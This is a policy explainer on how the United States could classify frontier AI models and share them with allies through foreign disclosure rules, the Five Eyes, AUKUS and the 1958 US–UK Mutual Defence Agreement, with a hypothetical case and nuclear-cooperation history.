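# Sharing classified AI with allies: the Five Eyes, AUKUS and nuclear cooperation agreements

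## What it means to classify AI, and which allies are concerned

The United States shares secrets with its closest allies through a handful of agreements covering nuclear weapons, intelligence and some defence technology. The oldest grew out of the Second World War and the early Cold War, and the newest, AUKUS, dates from 2021. None was written for frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. For years that gap hardly mattered, because American companies sold their best models to customers in most of the world. In 2026 the US government started to treat access to those models as a security matter, for allies as well as rivals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use these models is moving quietly from open politics into national security.

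Suppose a US agency classifies a frontier model or a method of training one. Google DeepMind, which is American-owned and based in London, may already be using the same method. The governments of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand may have been planning to test the model or run it on their own networks. All of them would initially be shut out, along with nearly every American, because classification excludes everyone who lacks specific permission. Who then gets access depends on the kind of secret, what American officials decide to release, and which agreements each country has signed.

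### How something becomes classified

Classified information is information that a government has marked as secret and that only people with a clearance and a need for it may receive. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, traces the American rules to a mix of executive orders, public laws and administrative directives. The main order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) cited it as the governing order in a notice of 17 August 2026.

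The order sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice-president and officials with designated or delegated authority may classify information in the first place, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, two of which readily fit AI: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, probably count as "information" because the order's definition applies regardless of physical form.

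The harder condition is that the government may classify only what it owns, controls, produced or had produced for it. At least on a plain reading, a model that a company trains with its own money on its own computers meets none of those descriptions, so an official can't classify it as Secret just because they think it is dangerous.

So the scenario needs an earlier step that brings the model into government hands. An agency could build the model itself, pay a company to build it, or perhaps compel a company to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, though she adds that people dispute how far this would work in practice. A model built under such a contract would look a lot like something produced for the government.

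The order defines nearly fifty terms, but "control" isn't one of them. If a company gives its weights to an agency for testing, the agency's test results are plainly government information. It is much less clear whether the weights have come under government control, and the company's lawyers would presumably want that settled in writing before the company hands anything over.

Government contractors, licensees and grant-holders are more closely tied to the classification system than other companies. If they produce information they believe should be classified, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A laboratory with a US defence contract could therefore have to submit some of its own work for review.

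The government can't classify everything it holds. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. People could disagree about a training method, which its inventors might call basic science and an intelligence official might call instructions for building a cyberweapon. Classification can also last a long time relative to the pace of AI development. The official must set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years if the official can't identify an earlier date, and the limit is usually twenty-five. Ten years before December 2026, nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An official might do better to choose an event, such as the release of an equally capable model elsewhere.

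### Who may see it, and who may pass it on

The Obama administration's order sets three requirements for access. An agency must find the person eligible (the clearance), and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the particular information to perform or assist in an authorised governmental function. A researcher who would find a training method useful for next year's product doesn't qualify, whatever clearance they hold. For exceptionally sensitive matters, an agency can also set up a special access programme, which limits access to a small list of people and applies stricter rules than the classification level alone requires.

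Foreigners' access also depends on the releasability marking, a label on a classified item that shows which countries may receive it. NOFORN means that no foreign national may receive the item. REL TO is followed by a list of countries, so an item marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY" is Secret and releasable to the Five Eyes governments. The label records the result of foreign disclosure, the US procedure for deciding whether classified information may go to a foreign government. NOFORN applies to foreign nationals wherever they are, so it excludes a British engineer in California as well as one in London. A REL TO marking permits release to a country's government, but a private laboratory in that country still needs its own permission.

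Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass an item on without the consent of the state or agency that produced it. The rule is looser inside the US government, where one agency may give another agency's classified information to a third agency without asking, unless the originator has marked the item to forbid this. An agency may release such information to a foreign government only under a statute, the order or its directives, or the president's direction, or with the originating agency's consent.

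The rule is stricter between governments. If the United States gave the UK a classified assessment of a model's hacking ability, the UK could not forward it to Canada, or to DeepMind, without US permission. The United States, in turn, must protect foreign government information at least as well as the government that provided it requires, and it presumes that any unauthorised disclosure of that information damages US national security. This category also includes material that the US government produces under a joint arrangement, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. The United States might therefore need the UK's agreement to release the results of a joint US–UK model test.

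One part of the order fits AI badly. Anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", must carry the original markings over to the new text. This is easy to apply to an analyst writing a memo, but it's hard to say what it means for a classified model that writes thousands of answers an hour, most of them about nothing secret. Someone would have to write guidance for this, and it would matter a great deal to an ally that received only the answers.

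### Restricted Data

The ordinary classified information discussed so far becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Restricted Data, the US legal category for information about nuclear weapons and related subjects, is secret by statute from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, unless the government declassifies it. On the government's reading, this applies no matter who had the idea, so a private inventor with no government ties can produce Restricted Data. Executive Order 13526 leaves this category to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

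The difference matters because a rule of that second type would avoid the ownership problem. Congress has passed no such law for AI. A model trained to design warheads might well contain Restricted Data, but that would be because the category covers warhead design, whether or not AI is involved.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine what would happen if Congress copied the nuclear approach and let agencies classify AI research done outside government. They think this would be sound policy but hard to defend in court. An agency would first need new legislation from Congress. Stopping researchers from publishing would then count as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark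 and Scher also judge that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, the government could restrict a finished model more easily than a training method, even though a training method is easier for a rival laboratory to obtain because a person can remember it.

### Classification is not export control

People often confuse classification with export control, and the news in 2026 has added to the confusion. Export controls are licensing rules on sending goods, software or technology abroad, and they can apply to items that are unclassified and even on sale.

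*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), for example, told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. Nobody, including an American citizen, may see that process without clearance and a need to know.

In June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those it employed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. The models were not classified, and Americans needed no clearance to use them. American customers lost access only because Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

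Employees are included because of deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Canada. AI companies hire from all over the world, so this rule can apply to a large part of their staff.

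Classification and export control can apply to the same item, and removing one doesn't remove the other. If an agency declassifies a piece of defence technology, the owner may still need an export licence to send it to Australia. How export control applies to AI is also partly unsettled. Just Security points out that the debate has mostly been about chips and model weights, and that hardly anyone has dealt with outputs, meaning the text or code a user abroad gets from a model running in the United States.

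### Which allies are in which arrangement

The agreements that might carry classified AI have overlapping but different memberships.

| Arrangement | Members besides the United States | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement (1958) | United Kingdom | Nuclear weapons and naval reactor information |
| AUKUS (2021) | United Kingdom, Australia | Nuclear-powered submarines (Pillar I) and other advanced defence technology (Pillar II) |
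| Five Eyes | United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand | Intelligence, above all intercepted communications |

Britain is in all three, Australia in two, and Canada and New Zealand only in the Five Eyes, so the four allied governments in the scenario would not all get the same answer. An intelligence report about a secret model could go to all four under a Five Eyes marking, but an arrangement that used AUKUS to share the engineering would leave out Canada and New Zealand.

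Many close allies, including France, Japan and South Korea, are in none of these. The usual instrument for such countries is a general security agreement, a treaty-level promise by two governments to protect each other's classified information to an equivalent standard. The agreement covers how to protect information once it is shared, but doesn't oblige either government to share any.

### What is secret in December 2026

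Some frontier AI is already classified, mainly how governments use it. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that officials credit Maven, a Palantir military system that incorporates Anthropic's Claude, with cutting the targeting cycle in Iran from days to minutes. Military operations come first in the list of things a US official may classify, so the details of that work are surely secret, although Claude itself is a commercial product.

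The cyber benchmark is the other clear case, because the threshold for a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 is also classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Companies were eager to learn early whether models they were developing were likely to cross the threshold. Allied governments have even less information to help them guess which models might become harder to get.

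The order also set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government early access to such models. The order doesn't classify this framework, but the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* found it still unpublished on 10 September. An ally that can't see the framework is little better off than if it were classified. The framework is supposed to cover which "trusted partners" get early access after the government, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish in August whether any foreign government would qualify. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

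No private company's general-purpose model is publicly known to have been classified. The government might not announce such a decision, but the restrictions that have come to light all worked by other means. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story from September, describes a reported request to two companies. The request was made so that US systems could be secured before partners saw the models, and it needed no classification authority.

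Several proposals would go much further. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year and interviewed more than a hundred people for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examines how the government could run and guard such a project. They want the result "built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

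## Deciding what may be disclosed, and in what form

An allied government can see or use a classified model only if US officials approve access through the foreign disclosure procedure. *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), reduces the decision to a formula in which the US interest in providing access plus adequate protection by the recipient equals potential access. Access is only "potential" because officials can still refuse a country that passes both tests. US officials wrote these rules with weapons and intelligence reports in mind. None of the texts mentions a trained model, so we can only infer how the rules would apply to one.

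### Whose model is it?

The power to disclose information belongs first to the head of the department or agency that originated it. A disclosure official therefore has to establish which department or agency originated the model, and that also determines which rules apply.

The National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information, meaning classified information produced by or for the Defense Department, or under its control. The policy's main document, NDP-1, is classified. Intelligence Community Directive 403 covers national intelligence. Restricted Data can go to a foreign government only under the kind of cooperation agreement the Atomic Energy Act requires.

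For some models, it would be unclear which rules apply. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so a codebreaking model built for it could plausibly fall under either one's disclosure rules. A model that the Energy Department made for scientific work might fall under neither, in which case only the general conditions of the executive order on classification would apply.

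Disclosure gets harder to approve if several agencies contributed information. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), the directive that applies the National Disclosure Policy inside the Pentagon, bars officials from disclosing information that two or more agencies control unless all of them agree. It also bars them from disclosing anything a foreign government supplied unless that government has consented in writing. Because a model can sometimes reproduce its training data, if the Pentagon trained one on CIA reports and Canadian intercepts, the CIA and Canada would each arguably have a veto over showing it to Britain.

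The directive is more than thirty years old but apparently still in use. STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2026), a security checklist for computer systems, cites both the directive and NDP-1.

### The National Disclosure Policy

A classified annex to NDP-1 sets the highest classification level at which each country may receive information in each of eight categories. Three of these look relevant to AI. Category 2 covers equipment already in production or service and the information needed to operate it. Category 3 covers applied research and development, including fundamental theories and design. Category 4 covers the designs and techniques needed to manufacture something. A model would probably fall under Category 3 while engineers were testing it and Category 2 once the armed forces adopted it. The method for training it looks more like Category 4. Britain's limits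 aren't public and may differ between categories, so a British agency could be eligible to use a Secret model but not to learn how to make one.

Being under the ceiling isn't enough, because NDP-1 by itself authorises nothing. Officials decide case by case, and each disclosure must meet five criteria:

1. It is consistent with US foreign policy and national security objectives.
2. If the information got out, the risk to the US position in military technology or operations would not be unreasonable.
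3. The recipient will give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does.
4. The benefits to the United States are at least equal to the value of the information.
5. The disclosure goes no further than its purpose requires.

For advanced technology, the Department of Defense directive applies the risk criterion "regardless of the intended recipient". Officials must therefore assume that the technology has leaked and judge how much harm that would do, even when the recipient is an ally as close as Britain.

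The protection criterion covers both intent and capability. A government shows intent partly by signing a general security agreement. To judge capability, US officials use embassy reports, CIA risk assessments and surveys by visiting teams, who look at how the country vets people and guards information, factories and buildings. Under the directive, an official who wants an exception to the policy can't justify it just by writing that the country has received secrets before with no known leak.

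If a request exceeds the ceiling or fails a criterion, the official must refuse it or seek an exception. Exceptions usually come from the National Disclosure Policy Committee. Its general members are the State and Defense Departments, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other members, such as the Energy Department, vote when a case directly concerns them. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense can also grant an exception alone, as can their State Department counterparts if the agency responsible for the information consents.

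A committee member has to sponsor the request, and the committee needs ten full working days to consider it. For technology, the file must cover whether the recipient could reverse-engineer the item and whether anything similar is already available abroad. Availability could matter a lot for AI, because a leading model may have several equals within months, which would weaken the case for keeping it from an ally.

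US officials must also avoid giving foreign governments a false impression that secrets are on offer. DSCU explains that they may not discuss a system with a country at all, even in controlled unclassified terms, unless the country is authorised to receive the most highly classified information the system would eventually require. If a briefing on an AI model were clearly the first step towards a deal for its weights, the Pentagon would need authority to share the weights before giving the briefing. As a result, Britain might struggle to learn enough about a model to know what to ask for.

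The one shortcut applies in actual or imminent hostilities, when a senior US commander may disclose information up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the operation, and notify Washington of it. An ally in a joint campaign might get a targeting model's output this way much sooner than it could in peacetime.

### The intelligence rules

Intelligence Community Directive 403 (ICD 403), *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI first issued it in March 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

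ICD 403 encourages sharing more than the Pentagon's rules do. It still requires an identifiable benefit to the United States, but its policy is to share whenever doing so is lawful and clearly in the national interest. Agencies are supposed to write with foreign readers in mind, for instance by putting material they can't share in a separate annex.

It also distinguishes "disclosure" from "release", which suits AI well. Disclosure means showing information to a foreign recipient who doesn't keep a copy, while release means giving them a copy to keep. If the United States sends a model's weights to Britain, it has released the model. If a British analyst instead queries the model on an American server, the United States has disclosed something about the model and released whatever answers the analyst is allowed to save.

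ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets out the detailed tests, which resemble the military ones. Officials should be confident that the recipient will respect originator control and will use the intelligence only for the stated purpose, unless the originating agency approves another. In exceptional cases, though, ICD 403 lets agencies share even when the recipient's safeguards are probably inadequate, if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage. The Pentagon's directive would require a formal exception to share in such cases.

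Agencies generally need the director's approval to give a country intelligence about itself, unless that country helped to produce it, asked for it or agreed to it. An American assessment that compared a secret US model with DeepMind's work in London might count as intelligence about Britain.

Agencies should normally answer routine requests within seven working days. If they refuse, they must give written reasons and consider alternative wording, and the director settles disputes that lower-level officials can't resolve. These protections apply to the American organisation that makes the request, and the directive gives the allied government no appeal of its own. Foreign contractors that aren't affiliated with a state can't receive intelligence unless the director designates them.

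### The US–UK general security agreement

The United States has general security agreements with about 72 countries, according to DSCU. These agreements typically specify the channels for transfers, restrict onward sharing, allow security experts from each side to visit the other, and require an investigation when someone compromises information.

The US–UK agreement dates from 14 April 1961, and its text was secret for decades. Hansard's *HC Deb 08 March 2000 vol 345 c708W* (2000) records a defence minister telling the UK Parliament that the agreement was still classified and that both governments would have to agree to release it. In a diplomatic note that the UK Government published, the United States accepts that employees with British clearances may receive classified US defence articles under the agreement. A separate cooperation agreement, also published by the UK Government, relies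 on the 1961 agreement for storing, handling and sending classified material.

Originator control between the United States and Britain is older still. Under a policy approved in 1948 and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Britain was to seek US consent before giving third countries any information of American or joint origin.

British and American classification markings nearly match. According to the UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024), Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, but it has no Confidential level. It generally protects other countries' Confidential material as if it were SECRET, according to the UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). For defence equipment, the UK Government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) pairs UK SECRET with US Secret, and British recipients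 must keep the original American marking.

The choice of classification level would matter more for model weights than for a report. British staff with the right clearance and a need to know may copy another country's Secret document as far as an official purpose requires, but they must ask the country that provided it before copying a Top Secret one. These rules are for physical documents and don't fit software well, because running a large model means loading its weights onto many chips, and operators normally keep a backup. The two governments would have to agree which of these count as copies under the rules.

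Nationality could be a problem too. People who are neither British nor American would usually need written US approval to see Secret material in Britain. At Top Secret, access would probably be limited to people with no nationality other than British or American. An AI team recruited from around the world might lose much of its staff.

### Four forms of sharing

Sharing a model could mean several quite different things. From least to most revealing, they are:

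| Form | What the ally gains | What could leak | Can the US withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation findings | Knowledge of what the model can do | The findings, and clues to how the testers got them | No, though it can stop sending new ones |
| Use on US-run servers | Help from the model with real work | The answers, and through them a partial copy of the model | It can end access but not recover saved answers |
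| A copy of the weights | Independent use, and the ability to modify the model | The whole model | Only if the ally deletes every copy |
| Training methods | The ability to build such models itself | The recipe, perhaps for future models too | No |

Findings are easiest to share because officials can edit them. For example, they can report that a model is good at breaking into a certain type of network without including the prompts that made it do so.

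Server access keeps the weights in American hands, but it doesn't fully prevent copying. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes distillation, which is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its answers. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Britain's government is unlikely to try this on its closest ally. The more realistic worry is that a hacker or a spy inside a British agency gets hold of its account. The operator can limit the number of queries and watch for unusual patterns, which should at least slow the copying.

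The ally also takes a risk. Whoever runs the servers may be able to read the ally's questions, which can be as secret as the answers, and could cut off its access during a dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on. Allied officials could reasonably ask Washington for the same assurance.

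Giving the ally a local copy of the weights would solve both of its problems but create a much bigger one for the United States, because anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy the files, even if they run to terabytes. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers it should stop. SL1 is meant to stop hobby hackers and untargeted attacks, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading state hackers. SL5 should hold even when the world's best espionage services make the model a top priority. Such services, which can have more than a thousand staff, might recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before it arrives, or work out details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

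Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Tschirhart and Stockton that a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5. That would mean servers with no outside connection, a supply chain checked for back doors, and a building probably more secure than most of those where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Only the small groups working directly with the weights would face the full restrictions.

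RAND's levels measure something different from classification levels. A British site approved to hold Secret documents has cleared staff and good safes, but its AI servers may not withstand a foreign intelligence service. The American standard is also unclear. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent approaches to security among developers and sets out several ways to enforce common standards. Until the US government fixes a standard for classified weights, an ally can't know what "substantially the same" protection would require.

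Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in any year. With two equally secure, independent sites, the chance of a theft from at least one is about 4%, and with five it is nearly 10%. If the allied site were three times as risky as the American one, the combined risk for the two would be almost 8%, most of it from the ally's copy. Real sites aren't independent, since one hardware flaw could expose them all, but adding sites still raises the overall risk.

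A sealed server might be a compromise. When delegating authority to release something, Pentagon officials use a template to specify conditions, such as which forms of software are allowed or which parts may go only as finished assemblies. By analogy, the United States could install and maintain a locked machine in a British building, set up so that British staff could keep their questions private but couldn't read the weights. A copy of the weights would still be abroad, so the site would need strong protection.

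Training methods are the hardest to contain because people can carry them in their heads, as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did with the bomb secrets he gave the Soviet Union. But a method is of little use without chips and data, so a thief with few computers would rather have the weights, which work immediately. A rival with large data centres might prefer the method, because it could also help with the next model.

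### An invented example: three requests for one model

In this hypothetical case, a contractor has built Lantern, a model that finds flaws in software, for the Defense Department, which has classified it as Secret and NOFORN. A British cyber agency asks first for the test findings, later for server access, and finally for the weights. The example assumes that Britain's ceiling in the classified annex is high enough for all three, though the real ceiling may be lower.

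The findings are fairly easy to make. Both governments want to protect the same software, so sharing fits US policy. A leak would show an adversary what Lantern does well, and officials reduce that risk by removing the prompts and any unfixed flaws from the report. The 1961 agreement and Britain's security record are enough to show that Britain will protect the information. In return, the British offer results from their own tests of similar models, which is an identifiable benefit to the United States. The agency needs only a summary to plan its defences, so the disclosure is limited to what that purpose requires. The official approves an edited report marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR", and Lantern itself remains NOFORN.

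The agency next asks to use Lantern on American servers to check British government software. This still fits US policy, and it looks like a good trade because the British promise to report every flaw they find in software that both countries use. The arrangement has some precedent in the Department of Defense directive, which allows foreign governments to test classified US equipment under strict American control. Someone who broke into the British account could use Lantern to hunt for flaws or collect its answers to train a copy, but officials might judge that risk acceptable with query limits, logging and named users. The British would also have to protect the terminals and saved answers to American standards.

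Limiting the disclosure to its purpose is the hard part. An official can't check everything Lantern will write in advance, the way they could check a report before sending it. An off-topic question might bring out training data belonging to another agency or country that hasn't consented to its release. The official would probably insist on a version that handles only code and was trained without such data, and approve access for a few months at a time.

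Then the agency asks for the weights, because it doesn't want Americans to see which systems it is checking or to depend on a service that the United States can switch off. These are good reasons for Britain, and sharing with an ally still fits US policy in general terms, but the agency's reasons do little to satisfy the other criteria. If the weights leaked, an adversary would have a permanent tool for finding flaws, however trustworthy Britain was. If the United States keeps Lantern at SL5, the British site must offer substantially the same protection, and approval for UK SECRET doesn't prove that it does. Stronger British defences can count as a benefit to the United States, but the official has to explain how. The agency also doesn't need the weights to check software, since it can already do that through the servers.

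The official would most likely refuse. A sympathetic member of the disclosure committee could sponsor an exception, perhaps for a sealed server with a yearly review. The agency might do better to wait until a comparable model is on general sale, because a leak of Lantern would then matter much less.

### What presidential policy offers allies

An official who seeks an exception is expected to cite presidential or other high-level decisions showing that the disclosure fits US policy towards the country concerned. For AI, there isn't much to cite. The public text of NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, deals with allies in a single sentence. It requires the secretary of state to develop a strategy to engage allies and partners and to share, "as appropriate", findings from US intelligence analysis of foreign AI that threatens the United States. That sentence would help an official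 justify giving Britain an assessment of a Chinese model, but it offers little support for sharing an American model.

The memorandum also gave US agencies 120 days, until early October, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that users could reach from several secure networks. The exchanges are for what the White House calls the national security enterprise. Its definition covers the Defense Department (now the Department of War), the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role, but doesn't mention allied governments. The exchanges could make allied access harder, since a model trained on several agencies' data may need several agencies' consent before the US can share it with allies. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain more about allies.

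NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists international collaboration among the memorandum's aims. NSM-25 also told the Defense Department to assess whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with selected allies, which is much closer to what the British agency in the example wants.

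In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden framework pressed for shared international norms and had a civilian standards body test frontier models, whereas the new approach brings testing in-house. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but his main evidence is that both memorandums emphasize human accountability. The change looks sharper on cooperation with allies, because NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. An official who wants a joint project with Britain can no longer cite NSM-25 as current policy. NSPM-11 doesn't forbid such a project, but the official would have to find support for it elsewhere.

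## The nuclear route: the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement

Under the Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA) of 1958, the United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapons information, reactor technology and nuclear materials. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), it is the most comprehensive agreement of its kind between the United States and any country. Its history is relevant to AI. In 1946 Congress passed a secrecy law that shut Britain out of a technology British scientists had helped to invent, and it took twelve years to let Britain back in.

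### From pooling to exclusion

Britain was ahead at first. In the spring of 1940 two émigré physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and in July 1941 a British committee reported on how to build one. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British, who thought they had the better science, showed no enthusiasm. A year later Britain couldn't find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans, who now had the Manhattan Project, were reluctant to collaborate.

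In the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or tell third parties about it, without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve the arrangements for sharing information about large plants. Churchill also let the US president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. About twenty scientists from Britain, including Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, then went to Los Alamos.

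The postwar promises were weak. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After his death American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and papers published by the U.S. State Department show that the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

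In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers promising "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo by Arneson, records that they soon disagreed about what those words meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought they entitled Britain to help with its plutonium reactors. Truman replied that they covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

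Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made the argument irrelevant. The Act defined "restricted data" broadly enough to include nuclear power as well as weapons. It banned any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation", which covered Britain as much as the Soviet Union, could go to prison for twenty years.

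The Act allowed international agreements to override it, but only treaties approved by the Senate or agreements that Congress approved after the Act became law. Britain had relied on the Quebec and Hyde Park papers. These were secret understandings between leaders and met neither condition, so they gave Britain no protection once Congress legislated.

### Spies, uranium and a British bomb

Espionage helped to shape the Act. News of a Soviet spy network in Canada broke in February 1946, while the bill was going through Congress, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the project's Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Brown notes that the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

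The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain had some leverage, because a 1946 arrangement gave it half of all new uranium ore. Britain was stockpiling ore it couldn't yet use while the American programme ran short.

Britain used that leverage in January 1948. Under a deal called the modus vivendi, the United States got most of the ore and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, ending Britain's veto over using the bomb. In return, Britain got technical exchanges in nine areas. Arneson concedes that the United States was more restrictive in these exchanges than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 Act. The deal looks like a poor trade for Britain, which gave up a scarce material and a veto for access that US law could still limit.

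After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. Then Fuchs, by now a senior scientist at Britain's nuclear establishment at Harwell, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviets. A British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison in March 1950. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020), by Foreign Office historians, says talks between the United States, Britain and Canada stopped when he was arrested, but that the case didn't change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. Brown thinks the case ended any small prospect of a joint programme. Both accounts can be right, because so little cooperation remained by then.

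The spy cases supported both sides of the argument about sharing. Fuchs learned his secrets at Los Alamos because the United States had let the British team in, and Britain had cleared him. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who told the Americans that Britain was going to build a bomb, was also a Soviet spy. So American doubts about British vetting were reasonable. But the Act came too late to stop Fuchs, and Americans had also spied for Moscow. The Soviet Union, the country Congress most wanted to keep from getting the bomb, had one three years before Britain did.

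Congress gradually allowed nuclear sharing to resume. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, share data on reactors and on producing nuclear material. All the commissioners had to agree, and the president had to approve in writing after hearing from the National Security Council. The law still barred sharing weapons design. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, according to the Atomic Archive, and decided two years later to build a hydrogen bomb. A revised Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed a little more sharing, mostly for military planning and training.

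The real change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which made American defence officials feel vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts, and soon went to Washington to seek what he called "the great prize". The necessary amendments to the Act became law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the MDA the next day.

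### The legal machinery

The Act still starts from a ban. Section 141, in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, says that no exchange of Restricted Data with other nations may take place except as section 144 allows. Section 144, which follows the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, deals with information. Section 91, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, deals with equipment and materials. For military cooperation, the main permissions are:

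| What the United States may share | Section | Must the recipient have made "substantial progress" in atomic weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Data for defence planning, training, judging enemy capabilities and compatible delivery systems | 144b | No |
| Weapons data needed to improve the recipient's own weapons | 144c(1) | Yes |
| Data on military reactors | 144c(2) | No |
| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | 91c(1) | Yes |
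| Military reactors and material for them | 91c(2) and (3) | No |
| Nuclear material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes |

Neither section defines "substantial progress". In 1958 Britain was the only ally that could meet the requirement, because it had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs. The requirement makes sense as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because helping a country that already has them doesn't add a nuclear power. It also meant Britain could get American help only after doing much of the work alone.

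Every kind of military cooperation in the table has two further conditions. The recipient must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement, and the president must determine that the cooperation will promote US defence and security without unreasonable risk. The president has delegated the decisions on sharing information to the secretaries of defense and energy, so weapons scientists don't need a White House decision for each exchange.

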